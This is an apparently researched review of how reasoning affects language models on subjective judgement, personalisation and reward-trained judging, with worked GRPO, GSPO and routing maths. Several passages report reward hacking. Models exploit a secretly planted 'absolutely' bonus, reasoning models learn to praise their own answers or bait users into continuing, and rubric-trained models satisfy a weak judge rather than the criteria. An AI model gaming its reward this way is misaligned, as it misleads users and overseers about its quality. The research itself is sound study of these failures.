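Adding ranks is simpler than estimating probabilities, but it discards useful information. Suppose the first factor is 0.90 for "ignore", 0.09 for "support" and 0.01 for "dominate", and the second is 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Multiplying the factors and normalizing gives "ignore" a probability of 89%. With ranks, "ignore" (1 + 2) and "support" (2 + 1) tie at 3, so the system picks between them at random.

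RP-Reasoner still helped a lot. With it, all four models ignored an irrelevant preference in 70% to 78% of their replies. When given several preferences at once, they handled all of them correctly for 19% to 26% of requests, compared with at most 8% under a plain prompt. Nearly all of that gain came from requests where every preference was irrelevant. When the list mixed relevant and irrelevant preferences, the models handled all of them correctly at most 4% of the time. On cases that a commercial assistant had failed, the method handled everything correctly 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a plain prompt.

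### Does more reasoning make the problem worse?

Feng and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did poorly because its stronger reasoning makes it dwell on irrelevant details. They don't test this by varying how much GPT-5 reasons, and their results with chain-of-thought prompting are mixed. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-5's success at labelling which preferences to ignore from 6% to 28%, but lowered its success at ignoring them in replies from 7% to 0%. The prompts may explain both changes. The labelling prompt included a worked example, while the reply prompt included instructions to analyse the user's preferences and finish with a personalised suggestion.

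Comparisons between reasoning and ordinary versions of the same model are also mixed. In PersistBench, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B used irrelevant memories in its answers on 91% of items, compared with 76% for the ordinary version. For Kimi-K2, thinking lowered the figure from 62% to 50%. Thinking helped both models use relevant memories. The rates are high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and counted an item as failed if any of three answers failed.

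Irrelevant text that isn't about the user causes similar problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant passage to economics exam questions, which lowered models' accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points whether or not the models reasoned. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models reasoned for longer and did worse when the irrelevant text resembled the question. A memory on a related subject may therefore be harder to ignore than an obviously unrelated one.

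Emotion might also influence reasoning in this way. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) induced emotions with *activation steering*, which adds a set of numbers to a model's internal activity as it generates text. They derived these numbers from the model's activity while it read descriptions of events that had made people feel emotions such as anger, happiness or fear. The models then played decision games, such as deciding whether to accept an unequal split of money. The researchers measured the average change in the decision as a share of the possible range, so moving an offer from 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 counts as 0.2.

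Chain-of-thought made 18 of 23 small models more sensitive to the steering. For Qwen3-4B, the average change rose from 0.158 to 0.239. Turning on thinking mode also made the small Qwen3 models more sensitive, and decisions changed more when the thinking was longer and contained more emotional words. Lin and colleagues propose that a bias affects the first few sentences and then accumulates, because the model builds on those sentences and each further step can reinforce the bias.

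This is plausible, but the steering acted on every token, so longer reasoning was also steered more. A stored sentence such as "the user is grieving" isn't applied again at every token. The effect may also not be specific to emotion, since steering Qwen3-4B in a random direction changed its decisions by 0.245 with chain-of-thought and 0.162 without. The experiment is better evidence that reasoning can amplify a disturbance inside a small model than that reasoning makes models more emotional about their users.

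### Adaptation or distortion?

A model's reasoning should adapt when a fact about the user affects which advice will work. An assistant that knows a user is deaf, for example, should stop recommending phone calls. The same fact would distort the assistant's reasoning if it made the assistant more lenient about whether the user had been rude to a neighbour.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to decide whether a fact is relevant before seeing any answers, then check whether it changed the advice or only the wording. They would also have to try neutral sentences of the same length, and have people with the attribute compare the answers without knowing which one used it. These preferences alone wouldn't settle the matter, since the user who asked about the adopted children might well prefer to be told they had done nothing wrong.

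*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with their stored memories and one without. When the model was instructed to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42% of the time, and otherwise saw little difference. When it was encouraged to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. The researchers had selected pairs in which the memories made a large difference, so the results don't describe typical queries.

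People's choices weren't very stable. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. But LLM judges are not a good substitute. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2, which could see the same memories, chose it 67% of the time. A company that relied on such a judge to improve its assistant would probably make it more personalised than its users want.

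## What happens when reasoning is trained by reward on subjective labels?

Training can change how a model reasons, whereas a prompt can only draw on the ways of reasoning it already has. The simplest approach treats human labels like the answers to maths problems. The model reasons, gives a label and receives a reward if the label matches the raters'. Dong and colleagues tried this on Netflix's four judging tasks. One of their two models improved on every task, while the other got worse on three and its reasoning became shorter.

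### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

The basic training method was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek also used for R1-Zero. It compares each answer with other answers to the same question. At Netflix, the model wrote eight answers per item, and each earned a reward r of 1 if its label matched the gold label and 0 if it didn't. The *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

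where mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose six answers call a query sensitive, two call it acceptable, and the gold label is "sensitive". The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the item.

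Suppose the raters were nearly evenly split, and changing one vote would have made the gold label "acceptable". With that change, the two rare answers would have an advantage of 1.73 and the six common ones −0.58. GRPO pushes the model as hard towards a label that won by one vote as towards a unanimous one.

The full quantity that GRPO maximises is

average over i of [ (1/|yᵢ|) × Σₜ min( wᵢₜAᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) ] − β × KL

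Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio wᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. These probabilities differ because training updates the model several times on the same batch of answers. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once the ratio has left the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, and β, which was 0.04 at Netflix, sets how heavily this is penalized.

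### What Dr. GRPO and GSPO change

As *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out, dividing by |yᵢ| has the side effect of spreading an answer's advantage over its tokens, so each token of a long answer gets a weaker push. The table shows this for the group of eight answers above.

| Answer | Advantage | Push per token, GRPO | Push per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
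| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.58 | +0.0058 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.58 | +0.0014 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1.73 | −0.0173 | −0.75 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1.73 | −0.0043 | −0.75 |

GRPO favours shorter responses when the answer is correct and penalises longer ones less when it is wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues think this may explain part of the growth in response length that researchers have taken as a sign of better reasoning.

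Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to items that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one out of eight, but an advantage of 1 if four of the eight are correct. The lone correct answer to a maths problem may contain a rare insight, but on a subjective item it may only match a label that most people would reject.

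Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops both divisions, so the push depends only on how far an answer's reward is from the group's average. The last column of the table therefore no longer varies with length.

*Group sequence policy optimisation* (GSPO) changes the ratio w instead. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that because the reward belongs to the whole answer, the ratio should too. They use

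sᵢ = (new probability of yᵢ / old probability of yᵢ)^(1/|yᵢ|)

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose an answer has two tokens, one now 1.5 times as likely as before and the other 0.8 times. GRPO weights them differently, while GSPO gives both a weight of √(1.5 × 0.8) = 1.10. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, this made training more stable. GSPO still spreads the push over an answer's length, however.

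### The Netflix results

Dong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B for 400 steps with each method, rewarding only the final label. They reported results from the saved version with the best validation score. The table shows macro-F1 with reasoning.

| Task | Model | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | Mistral | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.802 |
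| | Qwen | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Reply sensitivity | Mistral | 0.646 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| | Qwen | 0.520 | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.504 |
| Text quality | Mistral | 0.465 | 0.490 | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| | Qwen | 0.512 | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| Title quality | Mistral | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.550 |
| | Qwen | 0.539 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.526 |

GSPO did best and GRPO worst of the three methods in every row, but for Qwen the gap between them was at most 0.013. On the three tasks where Qwen declined, all three methods left it below its untrained score.

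Dong and colleagues again blame the rigid style of reasoning that they think Qwen learned from mathematics. Mistral started well ahead of Qwen on reply sensitivity and still gained, which counts against the simpler explanation that Mistral had more room to improve. However, rigidity doesn't easily explain the results on text quality, where GRPO raised Qwen's score by 0.046 and Mistral's by only 0.025.

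Part of Qwen's decline may come from a mismatch between the reward, which counts correct labels, and the score, which is macro-F1. A model can increase its reward but lower its macro-F1 by choosing the common label more often, as judge A did. Accuracy figures would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't give them for the models in the table.

The choice of saved version is also puzzling. Qwen should still have scored close to 0.805 on query sensitivity after a few steps of training, yet the best saved version scored 0.749. Perhaps the researchers saved no version that early, or the validation items differed from the test items.

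Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen judges this way in *Think Twice*, using GRPO on pairs of chat, code and mathematics responses with a known preference. Their judge first picks a few of nine possible criteria and notes likely problems, then rereads the responses with those problems in mind and chooses the better one. A version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 82.6% on three benchmarks, while the best earlier judge in their comparison, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.7%. This shows that a model with a strong background in mathematics can learn to judge better from a reward for correct choices, but it does not directly test subjective judgement because the benchmarks include many objective questions.

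### Reasoning collapse

During GRPO training at Netflix, the average length of completed answers fell sharply after about 70 steps. Dong and colleagues call this *reasoning collapse*, in which the model's reasoning shortens during reward training as it moves toward guessing the label. In mathematics, by contrast, answers usually become longer as they become more accurate when reward training works.

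The paper's text describes a collapse toward zero length, but in its table Qwen's answers shrank only from about 300 tokens to about 170 on query sensitivity, and from about 280 to about 150 on title quality. An average of 170 tokens could mean that the model still wrote about a paragraph each time or, for example, that it wrote 300 tokens on 57% of items and only a label on the rest. The paper doesn't report the spread of lengths or what the shorter reasoning contained.

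Dong and colleagues attribute the collapse to guesses earning at least as much reward as long reasoning while using far fewer tokens. But their reward is 1 or 0 regardless of length, so it wouldn't push the model towards short answers if short and long ones were right equally often. The KL penalty should even push against the change, because the starting model wrote about 300 tokens. Two possible causes are that short answers are right more often, or that GRPO's division by length favours them.

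In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by length makes responses shrink when most answers are correct, because the preference for short correct answers then dominates. They say the effect is small in GRPO, where the pushes from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. GSPO upsets this balance because its clipping, as developers usually set it up, discards more wrong answers than correct ones. When they trained the same Qwen model with each method on the same questions about charts, diagrams and science, response length grew with GRPO and collapsed with GSPO.

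These questions had checkable answers, so collapse isn't limited to subjective tasks. It also depended on difficulty, as responses grew longer even with GSPO when Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder maths problems to the training data. They also tried multiplying each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division by length. With this change, a 7B model's responses to text-only maths problems averaged 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611, and its average score rose from 37.3% to 41.3%.

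The Netflix experiment could have distinguished between the two causes. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by length, so if the division caused the collapse, Qwen's reasoning should have stayed long with Dr. GRPO. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen with Dr. GRPO but report lengths only for GRPO.

The other possible explanation, that short answers were right more often, is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. GRPO compares answers to the same item, and longer, rambling answers may well be wrong more often. But untrained Qwen scored higher on query sensitivity with reasoning (0.805) than without it (0.748), so dropping the reasoning should have lowered its reward. And if shorter answers earned more reward because they were right more often, the trained model should have become more accurate, at least on the training items, but the paper doesn't show whether it did.

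How much reasoning shrinks may depend more on the number of possible answers than on subjectivity. A random guess at a yes-or-no label is right half the time, and always choosing the more common label can be right much more often. A guess at a competition maths answer is almost never right, so a model that stops reasoning quickly loses its reward. Training on yes-or-no maths questions would show whether reasoning also shrinks when the task is objective but guesses are often right.

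Jiao and colleagues saw a similar shortcut. They normally penalized their judge heavily if it didn't write its analysis in the required format. When they removed the penalty, the judge skipped the analysis and gave only its final choice.

### Three rewards for length

Dong and colleagues tried to stop the collapse by making the reward depend on length. They tested three designs on Qwen.

The *unlimited bonus* increased the reward with every extra token. Qwen produced repetitive nonsense until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. The paper doesn't give the formula, but if each token added 0.0002, as in the final design, a wrong answer of 8,192 tokens would receive 1.64 and a correct one of 300 tokens only 1.06.

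The *target penalty* took away reward for each token by which an answer fell short of a target:

reward = r + λ × min(0, L − L_target)

Here L is the answer's length and λ is the amount per token. Qwen's answers grew to almost exactly the target length, but the added text was coherent filler followed by a guess.

The *conditional bonus* paid for length only when the label was correct:

reward = r + λL, if the label is correct and L < L_target
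reward = r, otherwise

The table shows the results on the two tasks the researchers used.

| Reward | Query sensitivity, F1 | Length | Title quality, F1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| Correct label only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| Unlimited bonus | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Target penalty | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Conditional bonus | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

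The conditional bonus was the only design that beat the untrained model. It used a λ of 0.0002 and a target of 1,000 tokens. Individual answers would earn the following rewards with these constants, assuming the target penalty used the same ones.

| Answer | Target penalty | Conditional bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.900 | 1.100 |
| Correct, 980 tokens | 0.996 | 1.196 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 |
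| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.100 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

The conditional bonus rises to almost 0.2 at 999 tokens and then disappears, so a correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets a lower reward than one of 500. This makes Qwen's average of 980 tokens surprising. If its lengths varied by about 50 tokens around that average, a third of its answers would reach 1,000 tokens and lose the bonus, and an average of 900 would produce a higher reward. Either the lengths were extremely uniform or the training code kept the bonus at 0.2 above the target. The paper says the bonus is "capped", which suggests the second, but its formula removes the bonus at 1,000 tokens.

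GRPO also magnifies small differences in length. Suppose all eight answers to an item are correct, four with 300 tokens and four with 400. With the conditional bonus, their rewards are 1.06 and 1.08. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1, as if four answers had been wrong and four right. With the target penalty, length differences are also magnified when all eight answers are wrong, so the model learns to pad its answers even on items it can't judge. The conditional bonus gives every wrong answer a reward of 0, which may be why it produced better results at nearly the same length.

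But the conditional bonus doesn't guarantee useful reasoning. A correct guess after 900 tokens of filler gets the full bonus. The reward can also favour a less accurate model. A model that is right 90% of the time using 300 tokens averages a reward of 0.954, while one that is right 80% of the time using 980 tokens averages 0.957.

*OpenReward* (2025) uses a similar condition to train a judge that can look things up with tools. The judge earns a reward for using its tools only if its final verdict is correct. It searched too much without this condition, and too little when the reward depended only on the verdict.

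### What the length experiment leaves out

The most important missing comparison is with a Qwen model trained on the same labels to answer directly. Dong and colleagues say that the model without reasoning improved faster during training, but they don't report its final score, so it might also have reached 0.851. In the other Netflix study, on predicting plays and skips, training on labels alone did almost as well as training on rationales.

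The experiment also doesn't show that the longer reasoning caused the better labels. Length alone can't be the reason, since the target penalty produced answers just as long with a score 0.09 lower. To test whether the content matters, researchers could cut off the trained model's reasoning after 200 tokens, or replace it with reasoning about another item, and see whether its labels get worse. They could also set the target at 300 tokens to see whether Qwen needed more reasoning than before or just the same amount.

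The conditional bonus may not work as well on other models or tasks, since the researchers report it for only one 7B model and two of the four tasks. Larger models may also have less to gain. Without training on Netflix's labels, the commercial model scored 0.901 on query sensitivity by answering directly, higher than any Qwen or Mistral judge in the study.

### Rewards from a preference model

When a model writes a story or plans a week of meals, there is no label to match, but a reward model can score the response. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models to reason in this setting and included the control that the Netflix study lacks.

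1. A model first learns the format from about 6,000 example responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with reasoning in front.
2. It then receives about 7,500 real requests from users and writes eight attempts at each, with reasoning followed by a response.
3. A reward model trained on preference data scores each response without seeing the reasoning.
4. GRPO makes attempts that scored above their group's average more likely.

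For each model trained this way, the researchers trained a second model on the same requests and responses but without reasoning. The table shows the average score on three chat benchmarks and the score on a creative writing benchmark.

| Starting model | Chat, no reasoning | Chat, reasoning | Writing, no reasoning | Writing, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
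| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |

Reasoning improved chat for all four models and creative writing for three. The last row is the same Qwen model that did badly at Netflix. Training without reasoning raised its writing score from 49.8 to 72.6, and reasoning added another 3 points.

Reasoning also didn't collapse here. In the run for which Bhaskar and colleagues show lengths, both the reasoning and the responses grew longer during training, probably because the model can't produce a good meal plan by guessing, as it can a correct "yes".

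One comparison supports the idea that training in maths makes reasoning harder to adapt. The average score of OpenThinker2-7B, a Qwen-based model already trained to reason about maths, rose only from 37.4 to 40.5 on the chat and writing benchmarks, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 48.3. However, OpenThinker2 started with a higher score, and the two models differ in other ways.

Language models graded all of these benchmarks, so the scores could partly reflect the graders' preferences. In a blind ranking of responses to 50 prompts, people preferred the reasoning version of Llama to the version without reasoning 62% of the time. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable about 6% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

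The choice of reward model mattered more than reasoning did. The reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 39.0 on chat when trained with a strong reward model and 14.8 with a weak one. With the weak one, reasoning also lowered the creative writing score from 71.2 to 63.3.

A model can also learn to score well with the reward model without pleasing people. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. To test whether reasoning makes this more likely, Bhaskar and colleagues secretly added a bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of responses from the reasoning model and 19% from the model without reasoning. By step 100, both were at about 95%. Reasoning evidently helped the model find the loophole sooner.

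With the ordinary reward, the models developed different bad habits. The model without reasoning added more bullet points. The reasoning model more often praised its own response or ended with an offer intended to keep the user talking.

### Rewards from written criteria

A preference model gives one score without saying what earned it. Researchers can make the reward more specific by writing a list of criteria, or *rubric*, for each request and having an LLM judge check them one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

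reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) / total weight

If a user asks for a condolence message, the rubric might give a weight of 3 to acknowledging the loss, 2 to offering practical help and 1 to avoiding religious language. A message that meets the first and third criteria but offers no help earns a reward of (3 + 1)/6 = 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, whether the answer is correct. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with known answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

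Rubrics don't remove disagreement, because somebody has to choose the criteria and weights. A grieving religious family may want the language that this rubric penalises.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics on medical and science questions. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, to train one version and a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to train another. A panel of three leading models checked the judges' decisions but was not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

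With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The model was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge rather than the criteria. The judge often gave credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion, or covered the right topic without making the required point. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

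The training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had peaked, so it could not be used to detect the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes fewer resources than consulting the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. Within each run, the narrowing correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

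But a better judge can't fix a bad rubric. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

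The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted content was absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Models made all these judgements, and a doctor might value completeness more than the panel did. But the trained model's responses also contained more incorrect claims, which are harder to explain as a difference in preference.

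Researchers have proposed several defences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to count as "well-organized". But if all the criteria have equal weight and the number left out is fixed, a response's average score over many random selections equals its score on the full rubric. The template would still raise a response's score on average, so dropping criteria may do more to slow the model's discovery of the template than to remove the incentive to use it.

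## When is it worth making a model reason?

A company that uses a finished model can often choose when the model reasons, but it can't change how the model learned to reason. Reasoning costs more than a direct answer because the model generates more text. *Routing* means choosing which model, mode or persona should handle each input. A simple router chooses between a direct answer and a reasoned one.

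Suppose a judge checks 100 chatbot replies, and a reasoned verdict costs ten times as much as a direct one. Reasoning raises the judge's chance of being right by 12 percentage points on 30 of the replies and lowers it by 2 points on the other 70.

| Policy | Change in correct verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 0 | 100 |
| Always reason | 30 × 0.12 − 70 × 0.02 = +2.2 | 1,000 |
| Reason on exactly the right 30 | 30 × 0.12 = +3.6 | 370 |
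| Reason on 24 of the right 30 and 14 of the others | 24 × 0.12 − 14 × 0.02 = +2.6 | 442 |
| Reason on 38 replies picked at random | 0.38 × 2.2 = +0.8 | 442 |

Perfect routing is more accurate than constant reasoning at little more than a third of the cost, and even the flawed router in the fourth row is both more accurate and cheaper. Reasoning about the same number of replies chosen at random loses most of the gain. A router is therefore useful only if something in the reply indicates, before the judge starts to reason, that reasoning will help. If reasoning never made a verdict worse, a router could save money but couldn't be more accurate than constant reasoning.

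### Judges with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* provides the strongest case for leaving thinking on. It tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one is known to be better. Thinking raised the 4B model's average accuracy by 10.5 points. The last two columns of the table show how often a model was right only with thinking on or only with it off.

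| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on | Only "off" right | Only "on" right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 4.0% | 22.5% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 1.7% | 16.6% |

(The overlap figures in the bottom row imply a gain of 15 points rather than 19, so the two halves of the table may weight the items differently.)

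Based on these figures, a router that perfectly predicted which mode would be right could beat thinking on every item by only 2 to 4 points, but it would need thinking on less than a quarter of the items in any category. A real router would do worse, because some differences between the modes are due to chance, and two runs in the same mode would also disagree on some items.

Many Chat Hard items are traps in which one response is eloquent but wrong, or answers a slightly different question, and thinking helps the judge notice the error. On safety, which depends more on policy, a written rubric did better than thinking. With a rubric and no thinking, the 4B model scored 95.3%, and the 1.7B model scored 84.5%, against 71.7% with thinking. The smallest model was the exception and did worse with the rubric than with thinking. The study doesn't report how a judge did with both, which would be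 the most useful result for a company with its own guidelines.

Thinking also made the 4B judge harder to sway. In six tests, the researchers tried to change its verdict, for example by lengthening the worse response or telling the judge that 90% of people preferred one of the two. On average, the judge kept its verdict 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. But a judge can keep its verdict and still be wrong. And on a matter of taste, if 90% of people prefer one response, that is good evidence about the gold label, so ignoring it would be a mistake.

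In the same study, thinking took only 1.8 times as much computation as a direct verdict for the 4B model. That total includes reading the request and both responses, which takes nearly the same computation in either mode. Generating the judge's text alone took 3.6 to 7.3 times as much computation with thinking, depending on the category.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks for judges. Thinking brought the largest gains relative to the extra computation in mathematics and code. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made verdicts worse. In one example, the judge compared two responses to a question about how many times 7 divides into the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without thinking, it chose the more detailed response, which miscounted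 the contribution of 49. With thinking, it calculated the correct answer, 8, itself and chose the right response.

The "non-reasoning" judge in this study was prompted to give a short explanation before its verdict, so the study compares brief reasoning with long reasoning. It can't show whether a few sentences of explanation are better than none.

Both studies use benchmarks with a lot of checkable material. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to subjective judgement. Its judges see an image, a question about it and two responses, and decide which response is better on a single criterion. The criteria include expressiveness and clarity for open-ended requests such as captions and stories, and logic and conciseness for problems with a known answer. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels.

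| Judge | Open-ended, off | Open-ended, on | Known answer, off | Known answer, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |

Thinking helped both small judges, especially on problems with a known answer. The large judges gained little or nothing, and a difference of 2.5 points on those problems is only about ten verdicts out of 425. Only the InternVL rows compare two modes of one model, because Alibaba trained the two versions of each Qwen model separately.

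For the known-answer problems, Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses were right or both were wrong, so the judges had to assess the quality of the working rather than just check the answer. Thinking seems to help with this even when a program couldn't check the verdict.

Thinking also helped small judges assess each criterion separately. On open-ended requests where people preferred one response on some criteria and the other response on others, Qwen3-VL-8B gave a mixed verdict 34% of the time without thinking and 67% with it. Without thinking, it usually preferred the same response on every criterion. But three models trained with correctness rewards on problems such as maths and charts became worse at noticing such trade-offs when the problem had a known answer. This fits with what Dong and colleagues suspect, that training on checkable problems can narrow a model's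 judgement, though the general-purpose thinking models didn't show the same loss.

### How RACER chooses a mode

Zhang and colleagues propose RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), a router that learns when to turn on a judge's reasoning while staying within a budget.

1. The judge compares each pair of responses in the training data twice, once in each mode. The researchers record a reward r, which is 1 if the verdict matches the gold label and 0 if it doesn't. They also record the cost c, which is 1 for a direct verdict and 6 for a reasoned one that used six times as many tokens.
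2. Another model turns the request and the two responses into lists of numbers. From these, a small neural network calculates the probability that the judge should reason. This network is the router.
3. Training looks for the router with the highest average reward whose average cost stays within a limit C:

   maximise average r, subject to average c ≤ C

4. Before each update, the researchers give more weight to some training items than to others, to prepare the router for inputs unlike those it learned from.
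5. The router and a "price" for computation, λ, then adjust to each other, and the cycle repeats.

The reweighting in step 4 deals with the possibility that users will later send different requests. A router trained on cheap, easy comparisons might overspend when harder ones arrive. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider every way of reweighting the training items that stays within a set distance of the original data, and train the router for the worst of them. They use one set of weights for the reward and another for the cost:

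reward weight of item i ∝ exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ)

cost weight of item i ∝ exp((cᵢ − c̄)/τ)

Here r̄ and c̄ are the averages over a batch of items, and a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. Suppose the router's choices produce three right verdicts and one wrong one, so r̄ is 0.75. With τ = 1, the wrong verdict gets 48% of the total weight and each right one gets 17%. The reweighted accuracy is therefore 52% instead of 75%, and the router improves most by correcting the wrong verdict.

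For the update in step 5, the ideal probability of each mode is

probability of a mode ∝ exp((w_r × r − λ × w_c × c)/β)

where w_r and w_c are the item's two weights relative to its original weight, and β controls a small bonus for not becoming too certain. In effect, the router turns reasoning on when the expected gain in accuracy is greater than λ times the extra cost. In the example with 100 replies, reasoning costs 9 extra units. If λ is 0.01, reasoning has to add at least 9 points of accuracy to be worthwhile, so the router would choose it for the 30 replies where it adds 12. If λ is 0.02, it has to add 18, and the router would never choose it.

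The price follows from the budget:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − C − βλ))

The average cost is the reweighted one, and η is the step size. If the average cost is over budget, λ rises and reasoning must bring a larger benefit to be chosen. If it is well under budget, λ falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches a single best router, with the error in λ shrinking by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that any blend of two permitted routers is also permitted, which isn't generally true of neural networks, so the result holds only approximately in practice.

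### How well RACER works

The clearest results come from pairing Llama 3.1 8B, as the direct judge, with the version of it that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. "Random" uses reasoning as often as RACER does, but on randomly chosen items.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| RACER, limit 2 | 79.4% | 2.05 |
| Random, same rate | 73.0% | 2.44 |
| RACER, limit 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
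| Random, same rate | 76.1% | 3.15 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

With a limit of 3, RACER was slightly more accurate than reasoning on every item, at 70% of the cost. It also cost less than random routing that used reasoning at the same rate, so it must have used reasoning more often on items where the reasoning was short. The reasoning and non-reasoning answers came from two different models, so some of the gain attributed to reasoning may come from DeepSeek's extra training.

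RACER also beat three earlier routers when each judge was a single Qwen3 model with two modes. With a limit of 4, it scored 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% for the three model sizes, 0.6 to 1.1 points above the next-best router. But for the smallest and largest models, it used more of the limit than that router did (3.6 against 3.4, and 3.9 against 3.4), which may account for part of the lead.

The router's protection against changing inputs has two parts, cost weights and reward weights, but Zhang and colleagues switched off the cost weights for these tests. They tested each part separately on a smaller scale. When the new items needed more computation than the training items, the cost weights kept the router within its budget but lowered its accuracy. When the new items needed less, the reward weights raised accuracy. A company would have to guess in advance whether its inputs were going to need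 more or less computation.

Asking the judge whether it needed to reason saved almost no compute, because the Qwen3 models output "yes" for more than 99% of items.

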